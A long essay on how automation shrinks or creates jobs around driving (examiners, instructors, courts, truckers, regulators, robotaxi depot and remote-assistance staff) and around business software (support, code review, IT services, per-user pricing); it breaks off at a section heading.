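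Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency carried out about 1.8 million practical car tests in the year to March 2025, with roughly 1,600 examiners and a standard fee of £62. The country also has about 40,000 approved driving instructors. A test takes under an hour and a typical learner has dozens of hours of lessons, so if fewer people learned to drive, driving schools would lose far more work than examiners would. Learners were also waiting months for a test in 2025, so a small fall in demand would shorten the queue before any examiner lost a job.

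Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 still requires a licence for the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car, the person who sits in the driving seat and may have to take over. The user-in-charge is not responsible for how the car drives itself. Nobody needs a licence on journeys without a user-in-charge, so driving examiners will have more work if people buy self-driving cars with steering wheels than if they switch to robotaxis.

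American licensing offices do much besides testing drivers, including registering vehicles and issuing identity cards. PEF's *DMV FY26 Narrative* (2025), a summary by a New York public employees' union, puts the state's DMV workforce at 3,228. The department expected 292 people, or 9%, to leave that year and planned to replace them all. At that rate, it could lose a good part of its testing work over several years without laying anyone off.

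### Tickets, courts and the money they bring in

A driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and, after enough violations, loses the licence. California's equivalent of a ticket for a driverless car is a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. Police could issue these notices from July 1, 2026, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

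The notice carries no set penalty. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that police need not send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on the company to report itself. The DMV now reviews a notice for a violation that would have led to a fine and perhaps a court hearing. It can request video and records of the car's speed, steering and braking, so each notice may take more skilled work to process than a ticket.

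State courts in the US would have noticeably fewer cases if driverless cars became common, because traffic cases make up roughly half of their new cases. Most drivers pay their tickets without contesting them, so clerks would lose more work than judges. The effect on police forces is harder to assess because official counts don't separate traffic officers from other patrol officers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does count parking enforcement workers, and there are only about 8,000.

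Fines are a small part of most governments' income, but in 2019 the magazine Governing found nearly 600 American jurisdictions that got more than a tenth of their general revenue from fines and forfeitures. If automated cars led to fewer fines, a town like that could lose the money for its officers while it still needed them.

The Highway Patrol depends more on fees than on fines. California DMV's *How Big is the DMV?* (2026) shows that 20.3% of the money the department collects goes to the Highway Patrol and only 10% to the DMV itself. Much of the money collected comes from vehicle registration. If one shared robotaxi replaced three private cars, revenue from flat per-car fees would fall by two thirds, while officers would have the same miles to patrol. Total registration revenue would fall by less, because California bases part of the charge on the car's value and a new robotaxi is worth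 more than an old family car.

### Truck drivers who left early

People may already be leaving truck driving, or deciding not to take it up, because they expect driverless trucks. *End of the Road?* (Salman, November 2025), a draft economics paper, tested this by comparing areas where people had seen or heard more about Waymo's robotaxis with areas where they had seen or heard less. Robotaxis don't take truckers' jobs, but they are a visible sign that the technology works.

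#### Postal areas with robotaxis

Salman measured direct exposure by mapping the 136 postal areas that Waymo served between 2017 and 2024. For California, Salman compared areas that got robotaxis with areas in the same county that never did, using the share of active driving licences that are Class A, the type needed for tractor-trailers. After Waymo arrived, that share fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point more in the areas it served than in the comparison areas.

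The fall is very large, at between a fifth and a third of the average Class A share across Californian postal areas, which is 2.81%. Robotaxis had been running in California for at most four years, and a commercial licence there lasts up to five, so if expectations alone explained the fall, a great many drivers would have had to let their licences lapse at the first opportunity.

Rising rents are another plausible explanation, since Waymo chose dense and often prosperous neighbourhoods, and truck drivers who moved away would take their licences with them. Salman found no difference in trends before Waymo arrived, and allowed for yearly changes that varied with an area's income, education and density. But the data on those characteristics come from a survey covering 2017 to 2021, so they would not show whether a neighbourhood became expensive later.

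#### Friends in Phoenix and San Francisco

The second measure avoids this problem by looking at New York State, where Waymo had no service. Facebook publishes an index of how likely people in any two places are to be friends. For each postal area in New York, Salman calculated:

friend exposure = the sum, over all areas with robotaxis, of each area's share of the New York area's total Facebook connections

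The "connections" are index values that adjust for the number of Facebook users in each place. An area with many ties to San Francisco or Phoenix scores higher, and its score rises when Waymo expands in those cities. Salman compared areas within the same county, using records of 211,147 Class A licences issued between 2015 and 2023.

An increase of one standard deviation in friend exposure, a typical gap between areas, lowered the Class A share of new licences by 0.23 percentage points the following year, or 9% of the average. The margin of error runs from about 2% to 15%. Among people aged 42 or younger, the share fell by 0.41 points.

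Two checks support Salman's explanation. There was no such fall in Class B licences, which cover buses and smaller trucks, once all the controls were included. Those drivers spend more of their day on tasks other than driving. Exposure through friends to similar places without robotaxis also had no clear effect.

Some doubts remain, partly because New York's records don't distinguish first licences from renewals. The more exposed areas were also richer and had more graduates. The sharpest fall followed Waymo's 2021 launch in San Francisco, when the pandemic was disrupting both freight and the job market, so young people in better-off areas may have found better jobs than long-haul trucking. A federal rule that required formal training for new commercial drivers from February 2022 is a less likely explanation, because it also covered Class B.

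#### Fewer drivers, slightly longer hours

National Census survey data up to 2021 show a similar but much smaller pattern. With one standard deviation more friend exposure, the share of workers who drove trucks for a living was 0.033 percentage points lower, or 1.2% of the average share. The remaining drivers worked about 12 minutes more a week, compared with an average of nearly 45 hours, and earned roughly 2.6% more.

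Salman suggests that drivers who fear for their jobs work longer to save money. The same numbers would appear if fewer drivers had to carry the same freight, or if the people who left were mostly part-timers. In each case, the extra minutes would make up for only about a third of the hours lost from having fewer drivers.

Salman also found that drivers in more exposed areas were slightly less likely to have a mortgage. Households in driving-related jobs spent $2.60 more a month on alcohol and tobacco, which Salman interprets as a sign of anxiety. The spending finding is weak evidence about drivers because the job category also includes factory workers.

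The paper's least reliable number is its estimated fall of about 180,000 heavy truck drivers. Salman gets it by applying the 9% from New York to the country's two million heavy truck drivers, but the 9% is a share of new licences, not of people at work. Using the 1.2% from the national survey would give about 24,000, although that survey covers a broader group of drivers and only the first year of robotaxis in San Francisco.

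For comparison, the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that about 294,000 long-distance drivers were most at risk from automation, according to FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead*. It seems unlikely that a modest difference in what people hear from friends removed more than half that many drivers.

#### Why training falls first

Salman's model explains why newcomers should react before existing drivers do. In the model, a person chooses trucking as long as:

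truck wage ÷ (interest rate + yearly risk of displacement) ≥ other wage ÷ interest rate − cost of switching

Suppose trucking pays $55,000 a year, the next best job pays $50,000 and the interest rate is 5%. A newcomer has no switching cost, so a 0.5% annual risk of displacement cancels the advantage of the higher wage. An established driver who would lose $200,000 by changing trades stays until the risk passes about 1.9%. Both thresholds are too low because the model assumes that a displaced driver never earns anything again, but the newcomer's is always lower.

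Driving schools depend on newcomers, so a fall in recruitment affects them first. This can happen before any driverless truck carries freight. If a trade has 100,000 drivers and replaces 8% of them each year, it trains 8,000 people. If 9% fewer come forward, the schools lose 9% of their pupils in the first year, while the number of drivers falls by only 0.7%. Examiners who test truck drivers lose the same share of their work as the schools.

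Expecting automation can also speed it up, because if fewer people train as drivers, wages rise and haulage firms have a stronger reason to automate. Salman raises this possibility but does not test it.

### Permits, reports and investigations

Automation also gives public officials new things to check. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the government checks that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. A company, usually the developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and journeys with nobody in charge need a licensed operator. Robotaxi services can apply for a separate permit, which needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Inspectors will investigate the causes of serious incidents without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. Britain plans to bring the full system into force in 2027, so there is no record yet of how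 many staff it needs.

In California, a company first tests its automated vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for a deployment permit to run a commercial service. Under the April 2026 rules, it must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. DMV staff also review its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The company then reports its crashes, its miles and every time a car gets stuck in traffic and needs a person to move it. After a severe incident, the DMV can demand initial information within 24 to 72 hours.

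The Public Utilities Commission, a separate agency, also regulates robotaxi companies. Its requirements still apply, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Regulating self-driving cars takes far fewer people than licensing drivers, because the state deals with companies instead of individuals. California has about 28 million driving licences. In June 2026, by the Assembly committee's count, 36 companies had permits to test self-driving cars with a driver and six had permits to test without one.

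California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) estimates that the new rules will cost the state $2.7 million in the first year and $2.2 million in each later year. The State of California's 2026–27 budget provides $885,000 for seven Highway Patrol positions, or about $126,000 each. If the state spent the entire $2.2 million on staff at that rate, it could fund about 17 positions.

Companies will do more of the new work. California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) estimated that reporting would cost companies $6.8 million a year. That would pay for about 54 jobs at roughly $126,000 each, and probably fewer, since engineers cost more.

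| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Driving instructors, Britain | about 40,000 |
| Driving examiners, Britain | roughly 1,600 |
| All DMV staff, New York State | 3,228 |
| Parking enforcement workers, United States | about 8,000 |
| New driverless-vehicle work at California's DMV | 17 at most |
| Company staff reporting to California's DMV | about 54 at most |

The new posts could multiply if driverless cars spread, but probably more slowly than the fleet. A software fault is the same in every car, so one investigation covers all of them. In November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone and another incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Officers would have had to stop human drivers one at a time.

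Permit fees cover little of the cost of this work. A driverless testing permit costs $3,600. Even if all 36 companies with a testing permit paid that much every year, the fees would raise about $130,000, or 6% of the DMV's continuing cost. Legislative analysts expect the Motor Vehicle Account, a state fund that relies heavily on vehicle owners' fees, to pay for similar work under other bills.

Some of the money goes to outside contractors. In the California Legislature's analysis of AB 33, another bill on autonomous vehicles, the DMV expected to spend about $1.23 million a year on an evaluation, with $750,000 going to consultants and project management and $475,000 to its own staff.

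A rule can create more jobs at the companies it regulates than at the agency that enforces it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses a bill that would require at least one remote worker for every five driverless passenger vehicles at all times. A company running 1,000 cars around the clock would need 200 people on duty, or about 840 employees working 40-hour weeks. The committee expected the bill to cost the Highway Patrol millions of dollars a year, mostly for new staff, and said the companies' fees might not cover all of it.

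In California, remote workers still need a driving licence, but the DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts, so the worker, the driving school and the examiner could all be abroad.

### Can a licensing rule hold the machine back?

All these losses depend on the law letting the machine drive. Unions and professions often have enough influence to keep humans legally required, and requiring a driver protects the jobs of instructors and examiners as well as drivers. On this view, forecasts based on what the technology can do will predict the losses years too early.

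The California DMV's 2018 rules allowed driverless cars but banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the lack of driverless trucks there partly to pressure from organised labour. In 2023 the California Legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a human safety operator in these trucks by law. The governor vetoed it, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*. The DMV lifted its ban on April 28, 2026.

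The ban lasted eight years, but it has delayed driverless trucks by closer to one or two years so far, because for most of that period no company had a truck ready to run commercially without a driver. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, began hauling freight without drivers in Texas only in 2025. The delay is still growing because companies must now work through the permit stages.

The mileage requirement adds only months. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase can come from other states. Twenty trucks that each covered 100,000 miles a year would finish the remaining 100,000 in California in under three weeks, or all 500,000 in three months. The DMV's review of the safety case could take longer, and so could litigation. In August 2026 the Teamsters, the main American truck drivers' union, announced a lawsuit against the new rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California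 DMV over driverless truck rules*.

The ban protected California truckers' jobs from driverless trucks for a while, but it also moved some of the new testing jobs out of the state. Many Californian companies had to test their trucks in places such as Texas, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, and test drivers and technicians generally work where the trucks are.

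Salman's Californian data run from 2012 to June 2025, so every fall in truck licences that the paper attributes to robotaxis happened while the state still prohibited driverless trucks. If any of that fall came from people expecting driverless trucks, the ban protected truck drivers better than it protected the schools that train them.

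## Software: installation, support and review work

A state can require a person at the wheel of a truck, but few laws require a person to install a business program, answer its users' questions or check its code. People do this work because programs are hard to set up, confusing to use and prone to errors. AI can do a growing share of it.

### The work around a business program

A company that buys an accounting system usually pays for much more than the program. A reseller arranges the licences and keeps a commission. Consultants install the system, move the old records into it and adapt it to how the company works. Trainers teach the staff to use it, a help desk answers their questions, and security specialists look for ways an outsider could break in.

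Installation, support and review together often cost more than the program itself. Oracle, which makes databases and business software, has long charged about 22% of the licence price each year for support, so five years of support cost more than the licence. In a study for Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, the market research firm IDC projected that partner companies would earn $6.19 in 2026 for every dollar Salesforce earned. That figure includes the partners' own products as well as their services, and Salesforce had an interest in a high figure.

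Service companies also employ far more people per dollar of revenue than software companies do. In its 2025 financial year Microsoft took in about $1.2 million for each employee, while Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, took in about $50,000. Lower wages in India explain part of the gap, but moving spending from services to software would still remove many more jobs than it added.

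For most of these services, the installed base in the identity is the number of people who use the program. If 1,000 users each call the help desk 12 times a year and each call takes half an hour, the calls take 6,000 hours a year, the work of nearly four full-time employees at 1,600 hours each.

### From company servers to the cloud

Until the 2010s most companies ran their programs on their own servers. System administrators installed, updated and backed up these machines, and restored them after failures. A company that moves to the cloud rents computing power from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, or uses a program that the maker runs and updates for all customers at once.

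An early case study, *Cloud Migration* (2010), estimated that moving one company's system from its own equipment to Amazon's servers would have cut infrastructure costs by 37% over five years and could have eliminated 21% of support calls. The other calls would have remained because they did not depend on who owned the servers. The study did not estimate the effect on the cost of support staff.

Official US counts fit that division between machines and users. The 2015 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The later count of administrators comes from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and the later total for all occupations comes from its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The later figure for user support comes from Wagedex's *Computer User Support Specialists*, which republishes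 the Bureau's data.

| Occupation | May 2015 | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and computer systems administrators | 374,480 | 323,020 (May 2023) | −14% |
| Computer user support specialists | 585,060 | 717,190 (May 2025) | +23% |
| All occupations | 137,896,660 | 155,495,730 (May 2025) | +13% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,560 administrators in May 2020, so about two thirds of the decline came before AI could write much useful code. The number fell by an average of less than 2% a year, which ordinary departures could account for. The Bureau had expected 8% growth between 2014 and 2024, but its broader count, which includes the self-employed, fell 13% to 331,500, the national figure in O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends*.

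Few of the lost system administrator jobs seem to have moved to cloud providers under the same title. In May 2023 the industry that covers web hosting and computing infrastructure employed only 7,500 system administrators. Even if all those jobs were new, they would replace only about 15% of the 51,460 that disappeared. However, some cloud providers are counted in other industries, and many of the people who keep cloud data centres running have titles such as software engineer.

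On the customers' side, too, an administrator who learned to manage rented servers may now be called a "cloud engineer". The Bureau has no category for cloud engineers, so part of the decline is probably a change of title. Job advertisements give only a rough idea of demand for these specialists. The share that asked for cloud skills was 1.53% in 2022 and then fell noticeably, but demand was rising again by the time BHEF, a forum of business and university leaders, published *A Pivot in Cloud Computing*. BHEF suggests that a hiring slowdown at large technology companies may be one reason for the fall.

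Cloud systems need skilled people for some time after a firm adopts them. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, which draws on usage data from nearly 100,000 firms, found that firms used their rented computing power 33% more efficiently after a year and took four years to reach a stable level of efficiency. This tuning requires workers, but the study does not count them.

Over the same period, the Bureau's count of information security analysts rose from 88,880 in May 2015 to roughly 175,000 in 2023. Customers who rent servers are still responsible for controlling who can reach their data, which adds work for security analysts, but ransomware and new privacy laws would have raised demand anyway.

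Administrators' median pay also fell about 5% relative to the median occupation's between 2019 and 2025. It rose by 18.7%, to $99,130, while the median occupation's rose by 24.5%, according to Wagedex. As with mechanics, a fall in demand seems to have cut the number of jobs by more than it cut pay.

#### What causal studies cover

None of these counts can separate the effect of the cloud from that of other changes, such as software that lets one machine do the work of many servers. Economists have better evidence on firms as a whole. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (2020) uses the date when fast fibre broadband reached each area. Fibre makes cloud services practical, and a firm has little control over when fibre arrives, so the paper can compare firms that got it early with similar firms that got it late.

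Young firms that adopted the cloud grew in both revenue and employment. Established firms grew less, and they closed some sites and moved jobs farther from headquarters. VoxEU's *Cloud computing and firm growth*, a summary for general readers, reports that adopting firms spread to about 4% more local areas each year. These results cover all employees, so a growing firm could have hired salespeople while cutting server staff.

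According to the consultancy Avasant's *Cloud Migration Leads to IT Staffing Decline*, companies that had moved heavily to the cloud spent 31% of their IT operating budgets on staff, less than the average company. A vice president at Avasant's research arm said these companies were not necessarily cutting staff but did not need to add them as quickly. The companies that moved first may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

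### Cheap code and the steps after it

Moving to the cloud changed who looked after the machines, but people still wrote the programs. AI has made writing code much cheaper, and how this affects jobs depends on the steps after the code is written.

Developers save their work in small bundles of changes called commits. When a change is ready, they submit a pull request so that colleagues can check it before it goes into the main program. After testing, the team packages the program as a numbered release for users.

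Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who was active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption would have been using it privately. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for two kinds of tool.

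| What they measured | Tools that complete the line being typed | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers who also used autonomous agents had cumulative increases of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day.

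The increase in commits is unlikely to be just a burst of activity, since developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, settled at a gain of only 23%. The estimate for releases is less certain because the effect built up gradually, with no clear jump at adoption. The data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use, which accounts for much of the installation and support work.

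#### Why more code yields few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the ease of substitution, here between the code that AI produces and the human work that follows. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. If code and human work start with equal weight at one step, the relation is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

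Both quantities start at 1, and the power of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. Doubling the code while human work stays at 1 raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling under any weights as long as the ease of substitution is below 1.

When AI speeds up coding, a team can finish more features if its people move to the steps that are still slow. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a month, and each feature takes 5 hours to write and 5 hours to review, test and release. The team completes 100 features a month. AI then cuts the writing to 1 hour. If the programmers cannot review, the team still completes 100 features and the programmers have little to do. If everyone can do both, the team completes about 167, and the hours spent on review, testing and release rise from 500 to 833.

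That extra review work exists only if customers want 167 features. If they want 100, the work takes 600 hours, and all 400 lost hours come from writing. If AI also cuts the later steps to 1 hour per feature, 100 features take 200 hours, and customers would have to want 500 to keep the team fully busy.

Demirer and colleagues found little sign of such demand among consumers. The number of new programs rose strongly in the Apple and Chrome stores, less in Google's app store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. More of the new programs failed to attract even a modest number of users. Programs without users don't need support, so the support trades gain little from the increase in new software. Some of these programs may still find users later, because discovery takes time.

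#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to reviewers at a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per person within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

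The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues attribute an increase by a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

The firm's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Written comments are a better sign of careful reading, and the share of pull requests with a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

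Even so, the number of pull requests with a human review rose, on these figures, to about 2.4 times its earlier level (3.1 × 0.68 ÷ 0.89). It would have risen to 3.1 times that level if the firm had kept the old review rate of 89%. About a third of the growth in human review that the extra code would have required was therefore done by AI or did not happen. Some of the remaining human reviews were also quicker, since approving without a comment takes less time than writing one.

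The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that lighter review did no sudden damage. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The firm also did not limit spending on AI tools, so they regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical company would gain.

#### When nobody reviews

Labour moves to the slow step, in this case review, only if somebody insists on doing it properly. Open-source projects, whose code is public and whose reviewers are often volunteers, don't always insist. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI tool were closed without an explicit review. People with little history in a project got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did, whereas core members had the advantage when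 changes were written without AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a milder picture for 224 organisations that publish AI software. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. The study's "fleet operators" had fewer than 30% of their changes reviewed, but their rate was already low in early 2024, at about 50%.

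Review work can grow more slowly than code because AI does the review or because the team settles for less review. Less review could lead to more repairs, security incidents and support calls later.

### AI that answers the user

Question sites are the clearest case of users who stopped asking people for help. Programmers used to post problems on Stack Overflow for others to answer for free. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where the early version was less useful. By 2026, more than 70% of developers in a Stack Overflow survey cited by He and colleagues said they used AI daily.

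Hardly any of this lost activity was paid work. The volunteers lost readers and recognition, and the company that runs the site cut its staff by more than a quarter in 2023. The decline matters more as evidence that users will switch quickly when a machine's answer is good enough.

#### Support centres

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a business software company after it gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, and beginners improved the most. If the number of problems stayed the same, the company would need 13% fewer agent hours (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). The assistant used an early language model, and a person still handled every conversation.

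Companies now let AI handle many support conversations alone. Salesforce's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 and moved some of them to other jobs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 agents, but a year later it was hiring people again because quality had suffered. Both companies had a commercial interest in presenting their AI as effective, so Klarna's report of lower quality is more credible than the staffing claims.

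The share of conversations that AI handles overstates the labour it saves, because AI handles the easy ones first. Suppose 60% of cases are simple and take a human agent 8 minutes, and the other 40% take 25.5 minutes, so that the average is 15. If AI resolves all the simple cases, agents' total handling time falls by 32%. Their average case also becomes harder and takes 25.5 minutes instead of 15, which may call for better-paid staff.

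The United States had 717,190 user support specialist jobs in May 2025, which does not show a collapse in employment. However, the survey would be slow to show one because the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of responses. The May 2025 estimate is based partly on answers from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Customer service representatives, a separate and much larger occupation, were still among the ten largest occupations in the country, with a mean wage of $46,590.

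#### IT service firms in India

India's large IT companies install and adapt programs, maintain old ones, run help desks and write code for foreign clients, which covers most of the kinds of work in this section. The five largest added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). That is growth of about 1% on a combined workforce of roughly 1.5 million. *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the rise does not necessarily mean steady demand has returned.

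TCS had 598,056 employees in September 2026, after adding more than 4,200 in three months and taking on 10,000 new graduates (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). Over the previous year, 13.3% of its staff left. At that rate, the company could shrink by about 80,000 people in a year without dismissing anyone, simply by not replacing people who leave. This would hurt new graduates most.

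The firms' contracts are under more strain than their headcounts. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) reports BNP Paribas India's analysis of results from 15 companies. Clients want the savings from AI passed on to them, which lowers prices and shrinks older contracts. New AI-related projects are growing, but the analysts expect revenue, excluding acquisitions, to grow more slowly in the year to March 2027 than in the year before.

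Suppose a client pays a firm $5 million a year for the work of 100 people. If AI lets 75 people do the same work and the firm passes the whole saving on to the client, its revenue falls to $3.75 million. To keep all 100 people busy, the firm needs a third more work at the lower price. A 25% price cut would bring in that much only if the elasticity of demand were about 1.3.

So far the firms seem to have kept some of the saving or found others. TCS held its operating margin at 24% and Infosys at 21% in the quarter to September, which Dhruvaraj's *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026) attributes to AI and tighter cost control. The rise in headcount makes a large fall in employment unlikely for this period, but it does not show which jobs grew, because a firm can hire for AI projects while it shrinks its help desks.

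Employment in the comparable American industry, computer systems design and related services, was almost flat. It fell 0.5%, from 2,380,600 jobs in December 2025 to 2,368,900 in April 2026, according to FRED's *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* (2026). Four months are too few to distinguish a trend from ordinary variation.

### Fees charged per user

Many software makers charge a monthly fee for each person who uses the program, so their income depends on how many users their customers employ. At $100 a month per person, a customer with 500 support agents pays $600,000 a year. If AI lets it manage with 250 agents, the bill falls to $300,000, even though the program is as useful as before and handles as many enquiries.

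The reduction also affects people who sell and support the program. A reseller on a 15% commission would earn $45,000 instead of $90,000. There would be half as many agents to train and half as many people calling the help desk about forgotten passwords. Like driving examiners, resellers and trainers can lose work even if AI does none of their tasks.

Software makers can protect themselves by charging for results. Intercom, which sells customer support software, set a price of $0.99 for each enquiry its AI resolves, and Salesforce launched its AI agents at $2 a conversation. At $1 each, 300,000 resolved enquiries would replace the $300,000 lost in the example. Thirty support agents could handle that many in a year at 10,000 each, so a maker whose software replaces 250 agents could earn far more than it lost.

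The new fee does not bring back the trainer's work or the password calls, though resellers might earn a commission on it if the maker still sells through them. The AI also creates some new work, since somebody has to connect it to the customer's records and check its answers.

AI can also increase the total a customer pays in per-user fees. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers increased their coding output by more than any other group, and the number of people reviewing code grew by half. If AI lets more employees do a task, a customer may need more licences for that task even if it employs fewer people overall.

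### How software differs from cars

A model that writes code can also review it, test it, write the manual and answer users' questions. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI's share of pull request authorship rose from near zero to about 90% in little more than a year, and AI review spread at almost the same time. By contrast, the software that drives a car cannot change its tyres, and automating repairs takes different machines, so mechanics can keep their work long after drivers lose theirs.

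It is hard to rely on complementary tasks to preserve software jobs, because AI that makes code cheaper may also do much of the review and support that the extra programs need. Bank tellers, by contrast, kept some tasks that cash machines could not do. In the invented team, keeping everyone employed required 167 features when only the writing of code was automated, and 500 when the later work was automated too.

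The delay that protects car mechanics is also much shorter for software, because a maker can give every user of an online program a new AI assistant overnight. Fixed-price contracts slow the effect on outside firms, because a client may have to wait for renewal to claim a share of the savings.

Old code also slows automation. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the code's age from that of the older technology it used. Banks, hospitals and governments run decades-old programs, often with rules that nobody has written down, and the people who know those programs have more time before automation affects their jobs than help desk workers do.

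## New service jobs and who gets them

AI can do much of the support work around a computer program, but a driverless car still needs people to look after it. A taxi driver keeps the car clean, refuels it and notices when something rattles. Without a driver, the fleet's owner has to pay other people to do these tasks, along with a few that human-driven taxis don't need.

| Work | What it involves | Who does it for a taxi with a driver |
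|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Clearing out the cabin between rides | The driver |
| Charging | Plugging cars in and maintaining the chargers | The driver, as refuelling |
| Mechanical service | Tyres, brakes, suspension | A garage |
| Sensor calibration | Realigning cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance sensors) | Hardly anybody |
| Remote assistance | Answering requests from the car's software | Nobody |
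| Roadside recovery | Collecting cars that stop or crash | The driver or a tow company |

Most of this work happens at depots. *First look at Tesla's Robotaxi depot in Irving, Texas* (Alvarez, 2026) describes permits for a site with a repair shop, a cleaning area, a dispatch office, 16 fast chargers and space for up to 212 vehicles. Some depot work is also automated. Waymo's cars move themselves around the lot, so the company doesn't pay people to do it, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off*.

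The work can be unpleasant. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) is an interview with an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots, whose job included cleaning up passengers' faeces, a task familiar to taxi drivers. It was published by a local outlet that is openly hostile to Waymo.

### How many remote assistants a fleet needs

When a car's software can't interpret a scene, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, while the software keeps driving. Tesla also lets its staff steer a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

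Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that drive more than four million miles a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. Staffing one post around the clock takes about 4.2 employees, so 70 posts need roughly 290 people, or about one for every ten cars.

The number of workers per car seems to have fallen a long way. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found 1.5 workers per car at Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since stopped running robotaxis. Those workers stepped in every two to five kilometres. The Cruise figure probably includes other operations staff, so remote assistance has fallen by less than the factor of fifteen that the two numbers imply.

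In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo did say in its reply that requests for help per mile have fallen materially and that staffing will follow. If the company reaches its target of 20,000 cars and requests per mile halve by then, it would need 3.3 times as many assistants, or nearly 1,000, for more than six times as many cars. If each assistant also handled a third more requests an hour, it would need only 2.5 times as many assistants.

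A fleet needs more staff than its average number of requests suggests, because many requests can arrive at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests at dark traffic lights that answers came late. Some cars stood still in junctions, and the company suspended its service that evening. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it reduces the number of available cars or calls in extra staff when its assistants are too busy.

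### Depot staff and a ratio that is easy to misread

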